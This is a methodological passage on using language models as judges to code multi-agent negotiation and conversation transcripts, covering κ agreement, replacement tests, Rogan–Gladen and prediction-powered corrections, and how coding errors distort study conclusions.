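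Agreement between models can't reveal errors that the models share. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 messages contain a behaviour. Two models each find 85% of these and wrongly label 3% of the other 800, and their mistakes are unrelated. They share about 145 labels, nearly all of them correct, and their κ is 0.69. Now suppose that 50 of the 800 messages without the behaviour are greetings to the whole group, and both models mislabel every one. They then share about 195 labels, a quarter of them wrong, and κ rises to 0.74. Because the number of shared labels is also closer to the true 200, a researcher who looked only at that number and κ would think that the coding had improved.

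Judge models from different companies are less likely to make the same mistakes, but they still can, since both follow the same codebook. Counting these shared mistakes requires labels from people or another independent source.

### A hard distinction and four judges

The hardest distinction in Nepal and colleagues' codebook is between a challenge and a follow-up question. An agent challenges someone if it raises a doubt the person has not raised. If the person mentions a worry and the agent asks for more detail, that is a follow-up question, even though the two can use nearly the same words.

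Two people coded the same 100 agent turns, and their κ for challenges was 0.34. The researchers then tested four models against the turns the two people had agreed on.

| Judge | κ for challenge | κ for praise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The choice of model hardly affects the coding of praise, but it may greatly affect the coding of challenges. The model that did worst on challenges was nearly the best on praise, so a good overall score would not have revealed the problem. The differences between models are uncertain, however, because the four scores depend on a handful of cases. The published agreement figures imply that both people saw a challenge in only about two of the 100 turns.

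Nepal and colleagues chose Sonnet to code challenges, and it found them in 1.2% of the agent's turns, although the agent's instructions asked for gently challenging questions. This surprised them, and they write that they checked the figure against every instrument they had. Challenges were probably rare whichever judge is right. The finding that 45% of participants received at least one challenge is more sensitive to coding errors, because each participant had about 57 turns from the agent on average. If the agent had never challenged anyone and the judge had wrongly labelled one turn in a hundred as a challenge, about 44% of participants would still appear to have received one.

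### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Nepal and colleagues chose their test before seeing any scores. A model could take over coding a label if its κ with the human answer key came within 0.05 of the κ between the two human coders. A mid-priced model passed for ten of the twelve labels. For the other two, challenge and insight, they used the more capable Sonnet.

Fixing the rule in advance prevents researchers from relaxing it for a model they like. Comparing models with people is also fairer than demanding a κ of, say, 0.80 for a label on which people reach only 0.65. But where people agree poorly, the threshold is very low. For challenges, a κ of 0.29 would have been enough.

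The comparison also favours the models. The κ between people covers all the turns, including those they found difficult, while the answer key leaves out every turn on which they disagreed. Suppose that half of all turns contain some behaviour and two people each misjudge a random 10% of turns. Their κ would be 0.64, but a model that also misjudges 10% would score 0.78 against the answer key. A model could misjudge nearly 20% of turns, almost twice as many as either person, and still pass.

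A fairer test keeps the difficult cases and holds the model and the people to the same standard. It needs at least three human coders. The researchers set one coder aside, calculate how well that coder and the model each agree with the other two, and repeat this for each coder. Here is an invented result for withdrawal, given as average κ.

| Coder set aside | That coder with the other two | The model with the same two | Who agrees more |
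|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.66 | 0.58 | The person |
| Second | 0.65 | 0.59 | The person |
| Third | 0.61 | 0.65 | The model |

This model could stand in for the third coder, but would be worse than the other two. The researchers should decide before the test how much worse a model they would accept. They also need confidence intervals for the differences, calculated by resampling whole games, because a gap of 0.04 could easily reverse in another sample.

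The result applies only to the category, prompt and model version tested. Providers regularly replace their models, and researchers have to repeat the test for each new version, even if it is better at everything else. If they have stored the labels from three people, repeating the test takes little more than running the new model.

### What a literal reading brings to light

*Qualitative coding schemes meet language models* (Fusaroli, 2026) describes a course in which language models were meant to make researchers think harder about what counts as repair, whereas much of the work on LLM judges aims to save labour. In November 2026, 17 participants at Aarhus University had the models label repair in conversations between children, some of them autistic, and their caregivers. A model that follows a codebook literally will sometimes disagree with experts because the experts rely on an unwritten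 rule. At other times, they disagree because the codebook has a gap or the text doesn't contain enough to decide the case.

The negotiation study may contain an unwritten rule of this kind. Gemini marked repair in 19 of the 40 rounds and human coders marked it in 6, with only 4 rounds in common. Yao and colleagues count a repair only if the partner takes up the correction, but the entry given to Gemini omits this condition. A generous reading of the entry could cover almost any negotiation with a counter-offer, so some of Gemini's 15 extra repairs could be correct under the printed rules.

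Coders may be unable to settle other disputed rounds from the text. If an agent asks "how much stone do you need?" before either side has mentioned a clash, it may have noticed a possible conflict, which the entry requires, or it may be doing ordinary planning, which the entry excludes. Coders can't tell which from the public message alone, though the agent's private reasoning might help.

A disagreement can also be a mistake by the model. The small models that Halterman and Keith tested often ignored the rules they were given, so a researcher would have learned little about the codebook from their errors. Repair seems to be hard for models even with careful instructions. In *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation*, Ngo, Rollet and colleagues asked models to work through human conversations in structured steps and found weak agreement with human coders, especially on recognising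 when a listener was signalling trouble.

Someone therefore has to read each disputed case and decide which kind it is. A missing rule goes into the codebook for human coders as well, while a gap requires researchers to decide what the category is for. If the model was wrong, the codebook should stay as it is. Researchers who keep rewriting the rules until the model agrees may end up with a category that is easy for the model to find but is no longer the one they set out to study.

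### Discussion among models

Human coders often settle disagreements by talking, and models can imitate this. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, had two model coders label material from education, law, sociology and medicine, with five labels per field and 500 examples of each. The coders first worked separately, and had to give reasons but could call a case undecidable. They then debated the cases they disagreed on and tried to derive new rules from the discussion.

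Coding was more accurate where the debates were intense and unresolved, possibly because coders who give in quickly often accept a wrong answer. Kim and Mitchell also found that the models acknowledged each other's views and offered alternatives, much as people do, but were poor at asking questions to clear up uncertainty. Two coders who never ask what the other means can reach a consensus without finding out why they differed.

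The result doesn't establish that discussion improves the labels, because intense debates may have been more common with some kinds of material. To test whether discussion helps, researchers would compare the labels from before and after the debate with human labels for the same cases. They would also need to compare discussion with methods that use less computation, such as having a third model choose between the two answers. Farjam and colleagues use a version of the third-model method, in which another model weighs the reasoning behind conflicting labels instead of counting votes.

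Until such comparisons exist, the most useful result of a debate may be the list of cases the models could not settle, which people can then label. People should also check some of the cases on which the models agreed from the start, because shared mistakes never lead to a debate.

### Linking labels to passages

People can check a judge's labels much faster if each label cites the lines it is based on. The negotiation judge was instructed not to explain its labels, so someone who doubts a withdrawal label has to read the whole round and perhaps earlier ones. MAST's judge gives a reason for each label, but a convincing reason can describe something that never happened. *TerraLingua* requires an exact quotation, which is easier to verify.

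A tool for checking a language model's labels stores the message number and the quoted words with each label. A program searches the transcript for the quotation and rejects the label if the words aren't there. This search reliably catches invented quotations, but a person still has to judge whether a genuine quotation supports the label. When the person opens a label, the tool shows the passage with the messages around it.

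Some categories need more than one link. For a broken agreement, the tool would have to show both the promise and the purchase that departs from it. The label also requires that the agent gave no warning in between, which no quotation can prove, so the person checking has to read all the messages from the promise to the purchase.

In Kim and Mitchell's system, a model first picks out the passages that seem relevant to the codebook, and the coders see only those. This order ensures that every label comes with a passage, but the coders can't label behaviour that the first model misses. Even when the judge reads everything, links from labels to quotations don't reveal missed behaviour, because a label that was never given has no link. To find missed cases, people have to read some rounds in full without knowing what the judge decided.

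## How coding errors affect a study's conclusions

Readers of the negotiation study will mostly want to know whether agents withdraw more often under strong conflict, or whether one model withdraws more than another. They will rarely care whether a particular round contains a withdrawal. Coding errors can hide a real difference in withdrawal rates or produce one that doesn't exist.

### Errors that shrink a difference

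Sensitivity and specificity measure a coder's errors on a yes/no label. Sensitivity is the share of rounds with the behaviour that the coder labels, and specificity is the share of rounds without it that the coder leaves unlabelled. If the behaviour is withdrawal, a coder with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.85 labels 70 of every 100 rounds that contain a withdrawal, and also 15 of every 100 that don't.

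The rate that a study reports combines the correct labels and the false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose agents withdraw in 20% of rounds without conflict and in 30% of rounds with strong conflict.

| | True rate | Correct labels | False labels | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 20% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| Strong conflict | 30% | 21.0% | 10.5% | 31.5% |

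The true difference is 10 points, but the study reports 5.5 because coding errors multiply the difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.55. This number, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for one who guesses. The study would need roughly three times as many rounds to detect the smaller difference as reliably as the true one.

Both observed rates in the table are too high, but errors can also make a rate too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates rare behaviour and understates common behaviour. For this coder, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 33% and too low when it is above 33%.

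If a behaviour is very rare, most of the labels reporting it can be false. When Yao and colleagues tested their judges, Gemini reported a threat in one of the 38 rounds (2.6%) in which people saw none. It reported threats in 2.4% of all rounds, so a 2.6% error rate could account for all of them. One error is too few to estimate a rate from, but the test doesn't rule out that most of the 68 threat labels are wrong.

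### Errors that create a difference

Suppose that two agent models both withdraw in 20% of rounds. Model A tends to open with polite caution, such as "I'd hate for us to clash", and then often makes its planned purchase unchanged. The coder sometimes mistakes these rounds for withdrawals, so specificity is 0.85 for model A and 0.95 for model B, which is blunter. Sensitivity is 0.70 for both.

The observed rates are 26% for model A and 18% for model B. The whole 8-point difference comes from coding errors. Adding more rounds would narrow the confidence intervals and make the false result look more certain.

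### Correcting an estimate with human labels

Researchers who know a coder's sensitivity and specificity can run the formula backwards. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

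For an observed rate of 26%, this gives (0.26 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.55 = 0.20, the true rate.

Researchers have to estimate the two error rates from rounds that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Suppose a judge with these error rates labels all 2,880 rounds and people label a random 400 of them. The corrected estimate of 20% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a margin of about 4 points, so the researchers would do better to use only those. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is better than one from human labels alone. The answer depends on the judge's accuracy and how common the behaviour is.

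Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of a mediocre judge. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose people find withdrawal in 19% of the 400 rounds. The judge marks 28% of those rounds but only 26% of the rest, so the sample probably contains slightly too many withdrawals. The simplest version of the method lowers the estimate by the full 2 points, to 17%.

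A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight that reflects how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. Here the weight is about 0.4, so the estimate becomes 18.2%. If the judge's labels were unrelated to the human ones, the weight would be close to 0 and the human estimate would be almost unchanged. In this example, the margin of error falls only slightly, from 3.9 points to 3.5. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would reduce it to about 2.4.

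### When correction fails

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by Youden's J, so it magnifies any error in its inputs. An error of 1 percentage point in the observed rate becomes 1.8 points when J is 0.55 and 10 points when J is 0.10. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula also assumes the judge does better than random guessing.

The formula also can't recover behaviour that a judge never reports. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction-handling agents that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect and reported none at all in one dataset. If ten of 100 rounds contain a behaviour, a judge that finds a fifth of cases and makes no false reports has an 11% chance of reporting nothing. *Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. Its one-in-five figure is a share of the kinds of defect, but the formula needs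 a share of individual turns. Similarly, error rates measured on whole rounds can't correct a count of messages.

Researchers often have to assume that a judge makes errors at the same rate across all the data it codes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether items from different peer reviews were similar. In a test, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs came from two human reviewers, but the test included no pairs of that kind. The paper describes the assumption of equal error rates as plausible but untested.

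In the negotiation study, the assumption gives a corrected repair rate of −17%, which is impossible. Opus found five of the six repairs that people had marked in the test, but also labelled 11 of the other 34 rounds as containing repairs. At that rate, Opus would label about 32% of rounds as repairs even if there were none, yet it did so in only 23.8% of the full data. With so few test rounds, the mismatch could be due to chance, or Opus may produce fewer false labels in the full data.

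The games where agents could see each other's projects provide clearer evidence that error rates vary. Showing agents the projects reduced the share of rounds labelled as having misaligned mental models from 37.5% to 1.0%. In the test, Gemini had wrongly applied this label to 4 of 24 rounds, or 17%. Even allowing for the small test, its false reports must be much rarer in these games, perhaps because the agents have less reason to argue about what a project needs.

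For withdrawal, the same correction lowers the rate from 32.6% to about 21%. The interval Lee and colleagues recommend then runs from 0 to 37%, so the 40 test rounds are too few to show whether the original figure is too high.

Comparisons between models are especially risky. If researchers use model A's error rates to correct the results for both models in the invented example, they get 20% for A and 5.5% for B. This correction increases the false difference from 8 points to 14.5.

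*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this with real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged whether the answers were right. By the answer key, Gemma scored 4.8 points higher than Qwen. But the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
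|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates more than doubled the error and still made the result look certain. PPI++ did put the right model ahead, but its interval missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J with an interval for each model, and weakening the conclusion if J is low or differs between models.

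Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the behaviour is more common in the human-labelled sample than in the full data, as long as the error rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that situation. With a finished set of transcripts, researchers can draw a random sample from each group they want to compare. Prediction-powered inference is then the safer method, though it requires more reading.

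### Comparing conclusions under two codings

These corrections assume that the human labels are correct. Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, assume that human coders make mistakes too. In their view, a substitute for human coding should differ from a human coding no more than two human codings differ from each other, and the study's conclusions should be the same under either coding.

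A simulation shows why a model's agreement with a human coder doesn't guarantee that its labels will lead to the same conclusions. Half of 225 messages have some feature, and recipients act on 25% of the messages with the feature and 10% of those without it. Each human coder labels 90% of messages correctly, so two of them agree on 82%. A model that imitates one coder also agrees with that coder on 82% of messages, but it copies the coder's mistakes and adds its own, so it labels about 76% correctly. The true difference in how often recipients act is 15 percentage points, while the median estimate is 11.8 points with the human labels and 7.6 with the model's. Among the simulated studies that met the agreement criterion, 36% failed the criterion about conclusions, nearly always because only the human labels gave a statistically significant result.

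Baranski and colleagues also had three language models recode three published experiments. The models met both criteria overall but still made large errors. Across all categories, the models assigned a label in 17.6% of cases and new human coders did so in 16.9%, but in one category the models did so in 45.4% of cases and the human coders in 19.4%. Some errors came from shorthand that groups of players had invented, and explaining the shorthand in the prompt helped.

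*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) applies the criteria to conversations between people and an AI agent. In the experiment, 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2 or another person, in most cases after a chat. In this game, defecting pays more in any single round, but both players do better if both cooperate. A program with fixed rules labelled what each speaker said, including any strategy they announced, such as tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move). Neither the program nor the human coders saw the players' choices or results.

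The two researchers labelled 386 statements themselves. They developed the program's rules on half of the conversations and tested them on 198 statements from the other half.

| Label | κ, program and final human labels | κ, two people before adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Announced strategy | 0.762 | 0.601 |
| Conditional cooperation | 0.814 | 0.868 |
| Question about the partner's strategy | 0.695 | 0.722 |
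| Prediction of the partner's behaviour | −0.008 | −0.007 |

For the announced strategy label, the program matched the final human labels in 87.4% of cases, while the two people had matched each other in 77.3%. The program met the criterion for this label and nine others in the table, but missed it for the remaining three. As in Nepal and colleagues' test, the comparison favours the program, in this case because it was compared with labels that had already been adjudicated.

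For the criterion about conclusions, Anwar and Georgalos repeated their main analyses with both sets of labels.

| Result | Human labels | Program's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that announce a rule | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| Cooperated after saying they would if the partner did | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Carried out a threat after the partner defected | 60.9% of 23 | 47.4% of 19 |
| Association between proposing cooperation and cooperating | 0.70 (p = 0.029) | 0.49 (p = 0.092) |

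Under both codings, speakers keep their promises far more often than they carry out their threats. In the full data, which the program labelled, speakers carried out 50% of 108 threats after the partner had defected. The comparison with human labels covers only about 20 such threats in each column, too few to show whether human labels would give the same rate. The association in the last row is statistically significant only with the human labels. This check also included the statements used to develop the program, so it is an easier test than the agreement test.

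### Withdrawal in rounds that fail to improve

Yao and colleagues use their labels to study "failed improvement", meaning rounds after the first in which the agents changed their purchases but still missed the best joint reward. Withdrawal's share of the labels rises more than any other label's when these rounds are compared with other rounds that missed that reward. They suggest that agents often avoid or cut short negotiations that could still have succeeded, and that developers should encourage agents to keep asking questions and making counter-offers.

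A program determines which rounds failed to improve, so that part is reliable, but the withdrawal labels come from Opus. The link between withdrawal and failure to improve doesn't show that withdrawal prevents improvement. Yao and colleagues call it correlational and treat it as a source of ideas for experiments.

It helps the comparison that both groups missed the best reward, so the rule that a better plan must have been feasible can't explain the gap. But the gap might come from another rule, which lets an agent qualify as withdrawing because it fears a repeat of an earlier failure. Every failed-improvement round has an earlier round, while the comparison group includes first rounds, which have none. Comparing only later rounds would be fairer. The degree of conflict should also be the same in both groups, since strong conflict could cause both withdrawal and poor results.

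Labelling errors could shrink or widen the gap between the groups. If Opus were as accurate in both groups as it was in the test, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 14. But agents that change their purchases may buy less of something, which Opus could mistake for a withdrawal. Suppose withdrawal occurs in 40% of rounds in both groups and Opus finds 88% of cases. If its specificity is 0.70 in failed-improvement rounds and 0.90 in the others, it will report withdrawal in 53% and 41% of rounds, respectively. The test contained only 23 rounds without a withdrawal, too few to compare specificity between the groups, so it can't rule this out.

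People could label 200 random rounds from each group without knowing which group a round came from. That would measure the gap to within about 10 points and show whether the conclusion depends on Opus.

Only an experiment could show whether withdrawal causes poor results. Yao and colleagues tried two related changes to the agents' instructions in small sets of games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With instructions to share their project details first, agents achieved the best joint reward in 28.8% of rounds, up from 20.7%. With instructions to reason about their partner's goals, the figure fell to 16.3%. The first change was tested in only 20 games, so chance could explain much of the rise, and neither change targeted withdrawal directly.

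### When coders agree and are wrong

Even a perfect correction would recover only the labels that careful human coders would have given. If those coders all misread the behaviour in the same way, the corrected rate will be wrong too.

Two coders can easily agree on a wrong label when the label presumes a motive. If an agent writes "I'd rather not risk a clash" and then buys less, both coders will probably mark a withdrawal out of fear. But a language model might write that sentence because it is a polite way to back down, and buy less because it made an arithmetic mistake.

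An agent's private reasoning may not reflect what led to the purchase. In the negotiation game, the instructions include a sample answer whose private part reads "They might want gold. I should bluff." An agent that later writes about bluffing may be planning to deceive its partner, or may be imitating the example. Coders who take the text at face value would agree with each other in both cases, so their agreement would not show which explanation is right.

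An experiment can test a motive more directly. Researchers could replay a round many times from the same point, with and without a penalty for overdrawing the pool. If the agent gives up the stone just as often without the penalty, fear of overdrawing is a poor explanation. If they can't run this test, a more cautious label would record that the agent gave up a better purchase and leave out the reason.

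Comparing labels with later behaviour is another useful check, but only if the behaviour isn't what nearly everyone does anyway. Anwar and Georgalos treat the match between the rules players announced and their later choices as evidence that the coding captures real behaviour. Players who announced tit-for-tat in chats before the game cooperated in their next decision 95.9% of the time. But players cooperated after 94.4% of all statements in those chats, so labels assigned at random would have matched behaviour almost as well.

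Accurate labels can also miss a behaviour that nobody talks about. In Anwar and Georgalos's games between two people, no player announced tit-for-tat in a message, so a coder would correctly report a rate of zero. But they estimate from the players' choices that about 40% followed that strategy. The estimate is imprecise because defections were rare.
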